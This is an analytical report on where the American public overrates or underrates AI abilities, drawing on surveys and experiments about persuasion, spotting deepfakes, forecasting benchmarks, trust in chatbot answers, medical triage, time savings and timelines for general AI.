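Revenue shows that people will pay for AI, but it doesn't measure how much more work they get done with it. AI 2027 was too optimistic about productivity. It predicted that AI would nearly double the speed of AI companies' software research by the end of 2026. The AI Futures Project has since explained that its estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR had not yet published a trial in which programmers took longer when they used AI tools. The AI Digest participants also expected AI to worry Americans more than it did. They predicted that 2% would name computers or technology as the country's most important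 problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

Driverless cars are the next large test of forecasts about AI adoption. In LEAP, the median expert expected them to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, the median member of the public 12%, and the median superforecaster 8%. Superforecasters have been the least accurate group on AI benchmarks, but they may be closer here. A company can release a better model to millions of people in a day, whereas companies have to build each driverless car and get regulators' approval to operate it. Hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines faced similar obstacles, and the superforecasters' lower forecasts for those were closer to what happened.

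## Which AI abilities does the public underrate?

The clearest evidence that the public underrates AI is in forecasting, because LEAP asked its US public sample about the same test that AI systems take. People probably also underrate how well AI can persuade them and how hard its fakes are to spot, but the evidence is less direct because surveys and experiments have mostly measured different things. There is little sign that the public underrates AI at essay writing.

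### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. The team came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

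The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved people, relative to the comparison group, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuader | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best online workers, chosen by tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
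| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned bonuses for being persuasive. In coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. No individual persuader in the first two experiments, coached or not, had a higher estimated effect than AI.

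AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People hardly noticed false claims, whose share in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with the feeling that the other party had lied or made things up.

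Americans seem to know that checking AI is hard. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey from July and August, only 20% said it is easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate. But people who know this in general may still not be on guard during a conversation.

In a fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people £1 and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Talking to an AI increased donations by 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

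These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation. So people who say a chatbot couldn't change their minds are probably wrong in the short term, but they could be roughly right about the effect of a single conversation a year later. The experiments also favored AI in some ways, since all the conversations were typed, between strangers, and with paid participants. A friend or a doctor might be more persuasive than a debater.

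It is harder to say how persuasive people expect AI to be. The polls covered so far didn't measure this, and related questions are ambiguous. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% of US adults said they weren't comfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate. Some may think chatbots have little to offer, while others may fear being swayed too easily.

Experiments in which people judge how much AI influenced them are more useful. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) showed 278 Americans descriptions of four products, such as a camera and a dog leash, then customer reviews and an AI summary in either order. People rated each product after every step. They consistently called the reviews more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes moved their ratings more, especially when the summary came first. Wang and colleagues conclude that people may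 underestimate AI's influence on them. That's plausible, but people can find reviews more helpful because they contain more detail and still know that the summary shaped their first impression.

In the 2026 paper *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 people talked to a chatbot that steered their moral judgments and to one that didn't. The participants found the two about equally convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that people were unaware of the influence. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in how convincing the chatbots seemed.

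People do sometimes notice AI's influence, though. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), researchers had an AI adviser tailor its advice to each person's situation. People moved closer to its recommendations and said they felt more influenced, but their opinion of the adviser stayed the same.

Noticing a chatbot's influence may not do much to reduce it. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment in which about half of the people who talked to a politically biased chatbot recognized the bias afterward, but they were swayed just as much as those who hadn't noticed. Warning people in advance seems to work better. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people warned about a chatbot's bias changed their views less and rated the chatbot as less persuasive.

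These studies suggest that people often underrate AI's influence on them, but none of them can measure by how much. To do that, researchers would have to ask people before a conversation how much they expect their views to change, then compare their answers with the actual change.

### Spotting fake images and video

Someone who is sure they can recognize AI-made video is implying that AI's fakes aren't good enough to fool them. In the March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 56% of Americans were very or somewhat confident that they could tell a real video or recording from an AI-generated one, and 42% were not so confident or not confident at all.

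In other polls, the share of people who say they can spot AI fakes varies with the wording. Verasight's *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos* (2025) reached 71% by counting people who were "somewhat confident", the middle of five options. Only 45% were "fairly" or "completely" confident. PhoneArena's *44% say they can spot AI fakes. Can you?* reports a CNET survey in which 44% of US adults said they could tell real photos and videos from AI ones. Pew Research Center found that many Americans don't trust their own ability to do so. The public is therefore divided about its own skill, and any overconfidence is limited to the people who say they can spot fakes.

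These self-ratings alone can't show who is right, partly because "somewhat confident" isn't a number. "Telling the difference" also takes two skills, catching fakes and accepting real footage. Someone who calls every video fake will catch every fake but misjudge all the real footage. A fair test would ask people to predict how many of, say, 40 clips they will sort correctly, and then have them sort the clips.

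Quinnipiac also found that 28% of Americans had shared a video that they later learned was AI-generated. The true share is probably higher, because people can report only the fakes they learned about. This also helps explain why people might be too confident in their ability to spot fakes, since the fakes they remember are mostly the ones they recognized, and they remember the others as real videos.

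Experience with older fakes can also mislead people. The Nation (2026) reports that Google's video generator can produce synchronized sound, so people can no longer rely on silence or mismatched sound to spot a fake.

People also miss AI content that nobody is trying to hide. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), researchers asked about 2,000 people whether the search results they had just seen included an AI summary, and roughly one in five answered incorrectly. Some were probably paying attention to something else, and failing to notice a summary is different from being fooled by a realistic fake. But inattention still matters, because people usually aren't told to watch for AI outside an experiment.

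### Arguments, essays and empathy

People seem to recognize AI text more easily than one might expect, at least when they compare it directly with a human's. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave people two unlabeled essays on the same topic, one by a person and one by an AI system. About nine in ten identified the AI's essay. Because the study used only one pair of essays, though, the result may reflect that AI essay more than AI writing in general.

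The participants also scored the logic of each essay. One group had received a lesson in logical reasoning beforehand and the other had not.

| Group | AI essay, average score | Human essay, average score | Scored the AI essay higher | Scored the AI essay lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the lesson | 3.46 | 3.78 | 31% | 55% |
| Without the lesson | 3.56 | 4.20 | 16% | 53% |

Cun and colleagues argue that people's prior views of AI shaped the scores they gave. Participants tended to see only strengths in the essay they preferred and only weaknesses in the other. Those who preferred the human essay said the AI essay lacked evidence, while those who preferred the AI essay praised it for citing studies.

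The experiment can't establish how much of this was bias, because the human essay may have been better. Participants gave their opinions of AI writing after reading the essays, so the essays could have shaped the opinions instead of the other way around. Leaving off the labels didn't make the comparison blind, since nearly everyone worked out which essay was the AI's. Some participants also erred in the AI's favor, praising its evidence without noticing that the studies it cited didn't exist.

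A cleaner test is to give people the same AI-written words and vary what they believe about the source. Researchers have done this more for persuasion than for quality. Esther Boissin of Cornell University and her colleagues found that discussing conspiracy theories with an AI weakened people's belief in them, whether or not people recognized that it was an AI, according to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* likewise reports little evidence that ChatGPT's persuasiveness depended on people knowing that it was an AI.

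If both results hold up, people can think poorly of AI's arguments and still be persuaded by them. That would be a reason not to judge an AI argument's influence by how impressive it seems.

The public doesn't clearly underrate AI writing in general. In Pew's 2024 survey, experts were more likely than the public to say that AI writes news stories and songs worse than professionals do.

Empathy may be a better candidate. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professional canvassers. They didn't know which they had talked to, so prejudice against machines had little chance to affect the ratings. But the canvassers were there to raise money, and a counselor or nurse would be a much harder comparison. People who felt convinced may also have rated everything about the conversation more highly. The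 nearest evidence of public opinion is the Bryson Gillette survey, in which many Americans said that AI can't feel genuine emotions. But someone could reasonably believe that and still think AI can write a comforting reply.

### Forecasting

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, tests predictions of real events that haven't happened when the forecasts are due, so the answers can't be in a system's training data. Every two weeks the institute releases 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics and Wikipedia. One asked whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain swimming record a month later. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction sites and include whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The institute scores each forecast with a version of the Brier score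 that adjusts for question difficulty, so it can compare forecasters who answered different questions.

*ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name, reported that expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The median forecast of a sample of the public ranked second on the leaderboard, behind superforecasters and ahead of every model. By October 2025 the public median had fallen to 22nd, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. Superforecasters still led with a score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). Many individuals in the public sample would have ranked below their group's median.

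The gap had narrowed further by July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

LEAP asked its panel when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, so the public's expectation can be compared with the benchmark's results. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives the medians that LEAP published in February: 2033 for the US public, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. AI systems had only tied with the superforecasters in 2026, and Lightning Rod Labs' *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, by a company with its own forecasting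 model, still ranked the superforecasters first overall in July. But for 2033 to be about right, AI systems would have to go almost seven years without pulling ahead. All three groups' estimates were probably too late, and the public's was probably the furthest off.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that AI has caught up with them. Its main objection, repeated in *Not So Fast*, is that the superforecasters made their predictions only once, in 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical link between the two sets of questions, which the institute says grows less reliable over time. This seems like the strongest objection. The error could favor either side, and a new round with superforecasters that the institute plans for fall 2026 should show which.

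Another complaint is that many of the questions cover topics such as weather, sports and financial data, where AI's advantage is access to data, not judgment. Market questions are a better test of judgment. In the spring, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) put superforecasters well ahead on those, at 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index. Epoch AI describes the index as running from 0 to 100, with 50 for an uninformed guess. It is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so the two scores correspond to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059. Cassi's result in July weakens this complaint considerably.

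It is less clear how much skill the market questions measure. AI systems on the main leaderboard receive the current market forecast along with the question, and Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied it, with a correlation of 0.994 between its answers and the market's. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether anyone did better than copying. As of August 11, none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the market forecast after a correction for the number of tests. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest. That fits the claim that the two are level, but being level on these questions could take little more than staying close to the market forecast.

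The Forecasting Research Institute's October post may understate AI's forecasting ability. As one reader pointed out, it compared a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, and crowds usually forecast better than their individual members. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines the forecasts of several models.

Other studies are weaker evidence. The system in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* scored 71.0 on the Brier Index, against 70.9 for the superforecasters' median. But it was tested on past questions, where it is hard to be sure that no later information leaked in. After reviewing claims like this, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) concludes that they don't yet show that any bot matches superforecasters. None of these disputes is about whether AI forecasts better than the public, though. People who assume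 they can predict world events better than a leading AI system are probably wrong.

### Long technical tasks and hacking

Public beliefs about AI's skill at technical work are hard to compare with measurements because pollsters have mostly asked about familiar tasks. Pew's eight tasks in 2024 included driving and writing songs but not programming or computer security. Quinnipiac asked people what they use AI for, but not how well it programs.

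LEAP's questions about time horizons come closest to answering this. The public's answers suggest that people underestimate AI's present ability only slightly, but that they underestimate much more how soon AI will complete eight-hour software tasks.

The public may well have underrated AI's hacking ability, though we can only infer this from a survey of enthusiasts, who are usually more optimistic about AI. Even they underestimated AI's performance on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench in the AI Digest survey. People whose idea of AI comes from films, though, might believe it can break into anything. Pollsters could find out by describing a specific task, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a company's website without help, and asking whether AI can do it today.

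### Do people underrate what they never see?

One simple explanation is that people underrate abilities they rarely see in use. This fits forecasting and long programming tasks, which few people outside certain jobs have watched an AI system do. It doesn't fit images and video, since 94% of US adults in the CNET survey said they had come across AI-generated images on social media. It doesn't fit persuasion very well either, because anyone who asks a chatbot for advice gives it a chance to persuade them.

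These abilities may have in common that people seldom find out how well the AI did. The table compares them with two abilities that many Americans recognize, according to the Bryson Gillette survey.

| Ability | Do most people encounter it? | Do they find out how well it worked? | Evidence that the public underrates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, film recommendations | Yes | Soon | Little |
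| Essays | Yes | Partly, by reading them | Little |
| Realistic fakes | Yes | Only if someone exposes them | Some, from self-ratings |
| Persuasion | Probably | Rarely | Some, indirect |
| Forecasting | Rarely | Months later, if they check | Strong |
| Long programming tasks | Rarely | Mostly programmers do | Strong for future progress, weak for the present |

Even people who see a lot of AI can go on underrating it, because some of its successes go unnoticed. A viewer recognizes a bad film recommendation and knows where it came from, but people don't notice a fake that fools them, and someone persuaded by a chatbot may not trace their new opinion to it. These few abilities aren't a random sample, though, and the judgments in the last two columns are rough.

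Pride may also lead people to underrate AI's fakes and its persuasiveness, because admitting that AI is good at these things means admitting that one is easy to fool. *Cognitive load, emotional asymmetry, and the third-person effect* (2026) defines the third-person effect as people's tendency to think that media messages influence others more than themselves. In *Does “distance lend enchantment”?*, a study of American attitudes to deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of real people), participants in one of the three focus groups dwelt on how badly other people understand and cope with the technology. Pride can't explain the late dates for forecasting and programming.

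An experiment could separate the two explanations by asking people to predict how many clips they and the average person will sort correctly, then telling them after each clip whether they were right. If overconfidence comes mainly from a lack of feedback, people should overestimate both themselves and others at first, and their estimates should fall quickly. If it comes mainly from pride, they should overestimate only themselves and be fairly realistic about the average person from the start.

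## Where does the public expect more than AI delivers?

In experiments, people tend to believe particular AI answers too readily, even though most Americans tell pollsters that they can trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever. People in experiments also expect AI to save them far more time on small tasks than it does. In some surveys, Americans expect general or sentient AI within a few years, long before the typical expert expects general AI, but these survey responses depend so much on question wording that it's hard to call them overestimates.

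### Believing a particular answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed each American participant 40 questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked for the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered difficult multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to check the answers, so they had to judge mainly from the explanations.

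The researchers compared these probabilities with the models' own confidence, the probability a model assigns internally to its chosen answer, which users normally don't see. One measure was calibration error, the average gap between confidence and how often the answers are right. It is calculated like the miscalibration in the ten-milestone example, but without squaring the gaps. Suppose someone gives 90% to 20 answers, of which 12 (60%) are right, and 60% to another 20, of which 10 (50%) are right. The gaps are 30 and 10 points, so the calibration error is 20 points.

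The other measure was discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones scores 50%. The models' internal confidence scored between 75% and 78%, while people scored 59% or 60%. People's calibration errors were also much larger than the models', mainly because people were too confident on the multiple-choice questions.

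Part of that overconfidence comes from the choice of questions. The researchers spread them evenly across the models' confidence levels, which left the models right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone with an accurate idea of how often a chatbot is right on ordinary questions would have been too confident on these. The choice of questions matters less for discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People scored poorly on that too, which means the explanations didn't help them much in spotting errors.

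In a second experiment, the models' answers were worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. People reasonably believed answers more when the wording was more confident. They also believed answers more when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (54%) than with a statement of confidence alone (57%).

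People judged the model's accuracy better when its wording matched its internal confidence, so that it said "I am not sure" when it had reason to be unsure. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match, and both calibration and discrimination improved. But people's own answers didn't get more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Trusting the model too much did them little harm because they had nothing better to rely on. Outside an experiment, though, someone who knows that an answer is uncertain can look it up.

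### Do better models solve the problem?

Someone who believes everything chatbots say becomes less overconfident as chatbots improve, even without learning anything. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) separated people's judgment from the quality of the AI by ensuring that exactly half of the AI's answers were wrong. High school graduates judged answers to hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Five groups of 25 people saw the answers with different accompanying text, and each person earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly. The table, calculated from the published accuracy figures, shows how often each group accepted right and wrong answers.

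| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the full reasoning and the one-sided argument persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Seeing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only two. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so chance could easily explain differences of a few points, including the apparent benefit of seeing both sides. The firmer result is that every group accepted roughly half of the wrong answers, even with money at stake.

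In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61% to 63%. The group was small, but longer explanations produced the same pattern in the Steyvers experiments.

Having chatbots state their confidence would help only if that confidence were accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) tested current models and found them overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, so their stated confidence would be least reliable on the questions where users most need a warning.

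This is consistent with the polls in which most Americans say that AI can be wrong, because someone can know that one answer in five is wrong and still find all five convincing.

### Medical answers

People's difficulty in judging answers matters more when the subject is their health. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), a language model answered 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients. Based on four doctors' ratings, the study classed 56% of the model's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. Lay participants did about as well as chance at guessing whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, and they were as confident when wrong as when right. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the low-accuracy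 advice.

The result is less alarming than it sounds. An answer that three doctors marked "maybe" accurate and one marked "yes" counted as low accuracy, so many of these answers may not have been wrong. The doctors' answers were short forum replies, some with spelling mistakes. Participants didn't know who had written the answers they rated, so their ratings can't reflect faith in AI. When the researchers named a source, people trusted accurate AI answers more if they thought a doctor had given them. Participants overrated the text itself, and they might have overrated a confident stranger's advice too.

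### The model alone and the model in lay hands

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of how people act on advice, rather than how they rate it. The 600 participants, all in Germany and without professional medical training, each read a description of a real patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and treating the problem at home. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again. The table shows how often they chose correctly.

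| Correct choice | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Before Ada | After Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 68% | 91% | 64% | 82% |
| See a doctor | 84% | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| Treat at home | 16% | 8% | 13% | 37% |
| All cases | 55% | 54% | 53% | 65% |

Ada's advice helped and ChatGPT's didn't, mostly because of cases that people could have treated at home. Ada nearly tripled the share of people who recognized these cases, while ChatGPT halved it. ChatGPT's large gain on emergencies wasn't statistically significant, and judging by the percentages, only 22 people in each group read an emergency case.

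The trial gives little sign of overtrust. After reading ChatGPT's advice, 83% of people kept their original choice. Of the 50 who changed it, 39 chose a more urgent level of care. In interviews with 24 other people, some expected ChatGPT to know more than they did, while others distrusted the data behind it. Some who found the advice confusing or contradictory decided to see a doctor quickly.

People are more likely to be wrong when they use a model's test scores to predict how much it will help patients. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* combines earlier studies of the same kind of decision. On average, language models working alone were right about 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the study, and lay people alone 47% to 62%. In the German trial, people who had read ChatGPT's advice were right 54% of the time, which is within the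 range for lay people alone. The studies used different cases, so the comparison is rough.

"AI can tell patients what care they need" could mean that a model usually picks the right level of care from a clear description, or that people who consult it usually end up choosing the right care. Enthusiasts who treat evidence for the first claim as proof of the second expect more than AI delivers. Skeptics underrate the model when they conclude that it can't identify the right care because people who consult it often choose wrongly. A patient deciding whether to rely on a chatbot needs to know whether people who use one usually choose the right care.

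Kopka and colleagues showed participants prepared answers instead of letting them chat, so the trial leaves out parts of real use. People typing their own questions might forget an important symptom, but they could also clear up a misunderstanding with a follow-up question. The participants also read about someone else's symptoms, and people who are ill themselves may decide differently.

Doctors also have trouble combining their judgment with AI's. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a second trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than doctors without it, but they took longer and didn't clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial, doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, but again they weren't clearly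 better than the AI alone. So a lack of medical knowledge can't fully explain why people get less out of a model than its test scores suggest.

Newer chatbots still seem to err toward caution. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots chose the right level of urgency for psychiatric cases 53% of the time, and 59% in a second run with less directive background instructions. In the second run, they caught 96% of emergencies, but 40% of all their recommendations were more urgent than necessary and only 1% weren't urgent enough. People who rely on a chatbot to catch an emergency may be expecting about the right thing, but relying on it to say when they can stay at home is expecting too much. However, AI models wrote the patients' messages in this test, and the chatbots could reply only once. *Evaluation format, not only model capability,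 shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the setup of such tests affects how many failures researchers find.

Records of real use are rarer. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) scored 15,555 real health conversations from four countries, including India and Nigeria. The share rated high-risk rose steadily from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. People may have brought riskier questions to newer models, so the increase doesn't prove that the advice got worse. But it's a reason not to assume that rising test scores make the advice safer in practice.

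### Time saved on small tasks

People can also misjudge AI on tasks they understand well. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,691 people from samples meant to represent US adults. They used 24 tasks that each take less than five minutes without help. The easy ones included naming an Olympic medalist and adding 27 and 56, and the harder ones included naming five medalists and adding seven numbers.

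In the first experiment, people could ask GPT-4o questions in a chat box on the same page as the task. A separate group only read the tasks and said whether they would prefer to do them alone or with AI.

| Tasks | Said they would prefer to use AI | Used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 38% |
| Harder | 46% | 57% |
| All | 33% | 47% |

On five of the tasks, an average of 2.3% of people said they would want AI, but between 21% and 54% used it. Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI.

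That may be right, but the experiment can't show that any individual misjudged their own behavior, because different people stated the preference and did the tasks. A preference also isn't quite a prediction, since someone can prefer to do sums unaided and still expect to use a chatbot when one is available. Anyone who typed a single prompt counted as using AI, even if they were just curious or checking an answer they already had.

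The second experiment is stronger evidence of a wrong belief about AI. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without AI, and another group did the tasks while a hidden timer ran.

| | Alone | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 97 seconds | 41 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Measured | 94 seconds | 86 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted well how long they would take without AI, so almost all of the error was in their predictions for working with it. They seem to have overlooked the work of using AI. Writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average, and waiting for and reading the reply took most of the remaining time. AI slowed people down on easy tasks, from 60 seconds to 70. If easy and harder tasks counted about equally in the average, AI must have saved roughly 25 seconds on the harder ones, so people had some basis for expecting a benefit. But the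 overall saving of 7.5 seconds was too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

People accurately predicted how much mental effort the tasks would take with AI, but overestimated how much doing them alone would take. The exaggerated hopes seemed specific to AI, because people expected to save only about 11 seconds when the helper was a highly intelligent person.

Speed may not have been the only reason to use AI, though. Before comparing times, Yu and colleagues removed wrong or poor answers, which made up 4.7% of the answers from people working alone but only 2.3% of those from people using AI. Someone who wants to be sure of a sum might reasonably spend ten extra seconds using AI.

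Experience didn't correct the error in the short run. In the third experiment, people who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% of people who had done the first two alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. Yu and colleagues measured both immediately afterward, so the results could reflect inertia, and people might learn better over months of use.

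These people overrated AI's speed on tasks where it can barely help. The same person could expect too much of AI on a two-digit sum and too little on a day of programming.

### When will general AI arrive?

The Sentience Institute, a US nonprofit, has surveyed Americans about AI since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* that the public expects human-like AI, general intelligence, superintelligence and sentient AI all to emerge within two to five years. Other surveys have either found very different expectations or found similar ones by asking very different questions.

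| Who answered | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| US public, AIMS | General intelligence | Within 2 to 5 years |
| US public, Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Expert-level AI, described in detail | 49% expected it within two years |
| US public sample, LEAP, 2026 | Software tasks of eight hours, at 80% success | 2037 (median) |
| Experts, LEAP, 2026 | AGI that beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050 (median), if it arrives before 2100 |

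An AI system with general intelligence should be able to finish an eight-hour software task, so the public's answers in the first three rows can't all be right. Different people answered each survey, but differences in question wording probably explain more of the inconsistency.

One of the AIMS questions begins, "If you had to guess, how many years from now". This wording implies that the event will happen, and many people asked for a number will naturally guess a small, round one. LEAP's question about software tasks had a precise rule for what would count, which makes the milestone sound like a technical achievement that is still far off. "General intelligence" could mean little more than a chatbot that seems to know about everything, and people who already talk to one may reasonably think that such AI is close.

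The four AIMS milestones are very different, yet the answers all fall in the same short range. Superintelligence, usually defined as AI far beyond human ability, should take longer than human-like AI unless human-like AI leads to it almost immediately. Some respondents may believe it will, but it seems more likely that many answered "soon" to anything that sounded like advanced AI.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) cites surveys going back to 2018 and 2019 to support the view that the public generally expects advanced AI earlier than technical experts do. Most of LEAP's numerical forecasts show the reverse, but LEAP's public sample gave the "rapid progress" future a slightly higher chance than experts did. Like the arrival of advanced AI, that future is a dramatic milestone rather than a quantity.

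Scoring the short timelines as failed forecasts would be unfair unless the respondents had seen a definition of general intelligence. The most recent of these AIMS surveys was in late 2024, so a five-year timeline from it runs to late 2029, and by then people could easily disagree about whether general intelligence had arrived.

### Does AI already have feelings?

In the 2024 AIMS survey, 17% of a nationally representative sample of Americans believed that sentient robots or AI systems already exist, 45% said they don't, and 38% weren't sure. Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026) reports that Americans' perceptions of mind in AI rose significantly between 2021 and 2023.

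The 17% do not necessarily overrate AI. There is no agreed test for sentience, so "not sure" is a defensible answer, and some philosophers and scientists take the possibility of sentient AI seriously, at least for the future. Respondents may also have had different things in mind, such as a chatbot that talks about its feelings or a secret system in a laboratory.

The result also depended on who answered. Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to a second sample from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Only 11% of that sample believed sentient AI exists, and 64% said it doesn't. The Prolific participants were more familiar with AI, and 64% said they had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the nationally representative sample. The two samples differed on 82% of the survey's questions, and differences in age, income, politics and exposure to AI couldn't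 reliably explain the gaps.

Steyvers, Palod, Kopka, Yu and their colleagues all recruited from Prolific too. Their experiments are good evidence that people make these mistakes, but weaker evidence of how common the mistakes are. People who know AI less well than these participants might be warier of a chatbot's answers, or worse at noticing wrong ones. If repeated use strengthens the belief that AI saves time, Prolific's participants may hold that belief more strongly than other Americans.

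## How do people judge an AI system from a few examples?

Nobody can try an AI system on everything, so people watch it handle a few tasks and guess how it will do on the rest. They have judged other people this way all their lives, and a person who can do calculus can nearly always add. AI systems break this pattern often enough that the guesses go wrong in both directions. The same habit may lead people to expect too much of a chatbot on a simple sum and too little on a day of programming.

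### What one answer tells people about the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) define the human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), as a person's belief that system f will answer question x correctly after seeing how it answered a different question, x′.

Researchers collected 18,972 examples of how people judge a language model after seeing one of its answers, using questions from 79 sets of test tasks that ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would get a question right, saw a model's answer to another question, and then estimated again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and collected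 more of those. Given one pair that had changed estimates and one that hadn't, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time, so the changes in people's estimates follow a pattern.

Wrong answers were more likely than right ones to change people's beliefs. The average chance of a changed belief, as predicted by BERT, was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, a right answer to a basic question about color does little for people's confidence that the model can handle complex chemistry, but a wrong answer is likely to reduce it. This makes sense for human test-takers, because nearly all of them get the color question right and only a wrong answer is informative.

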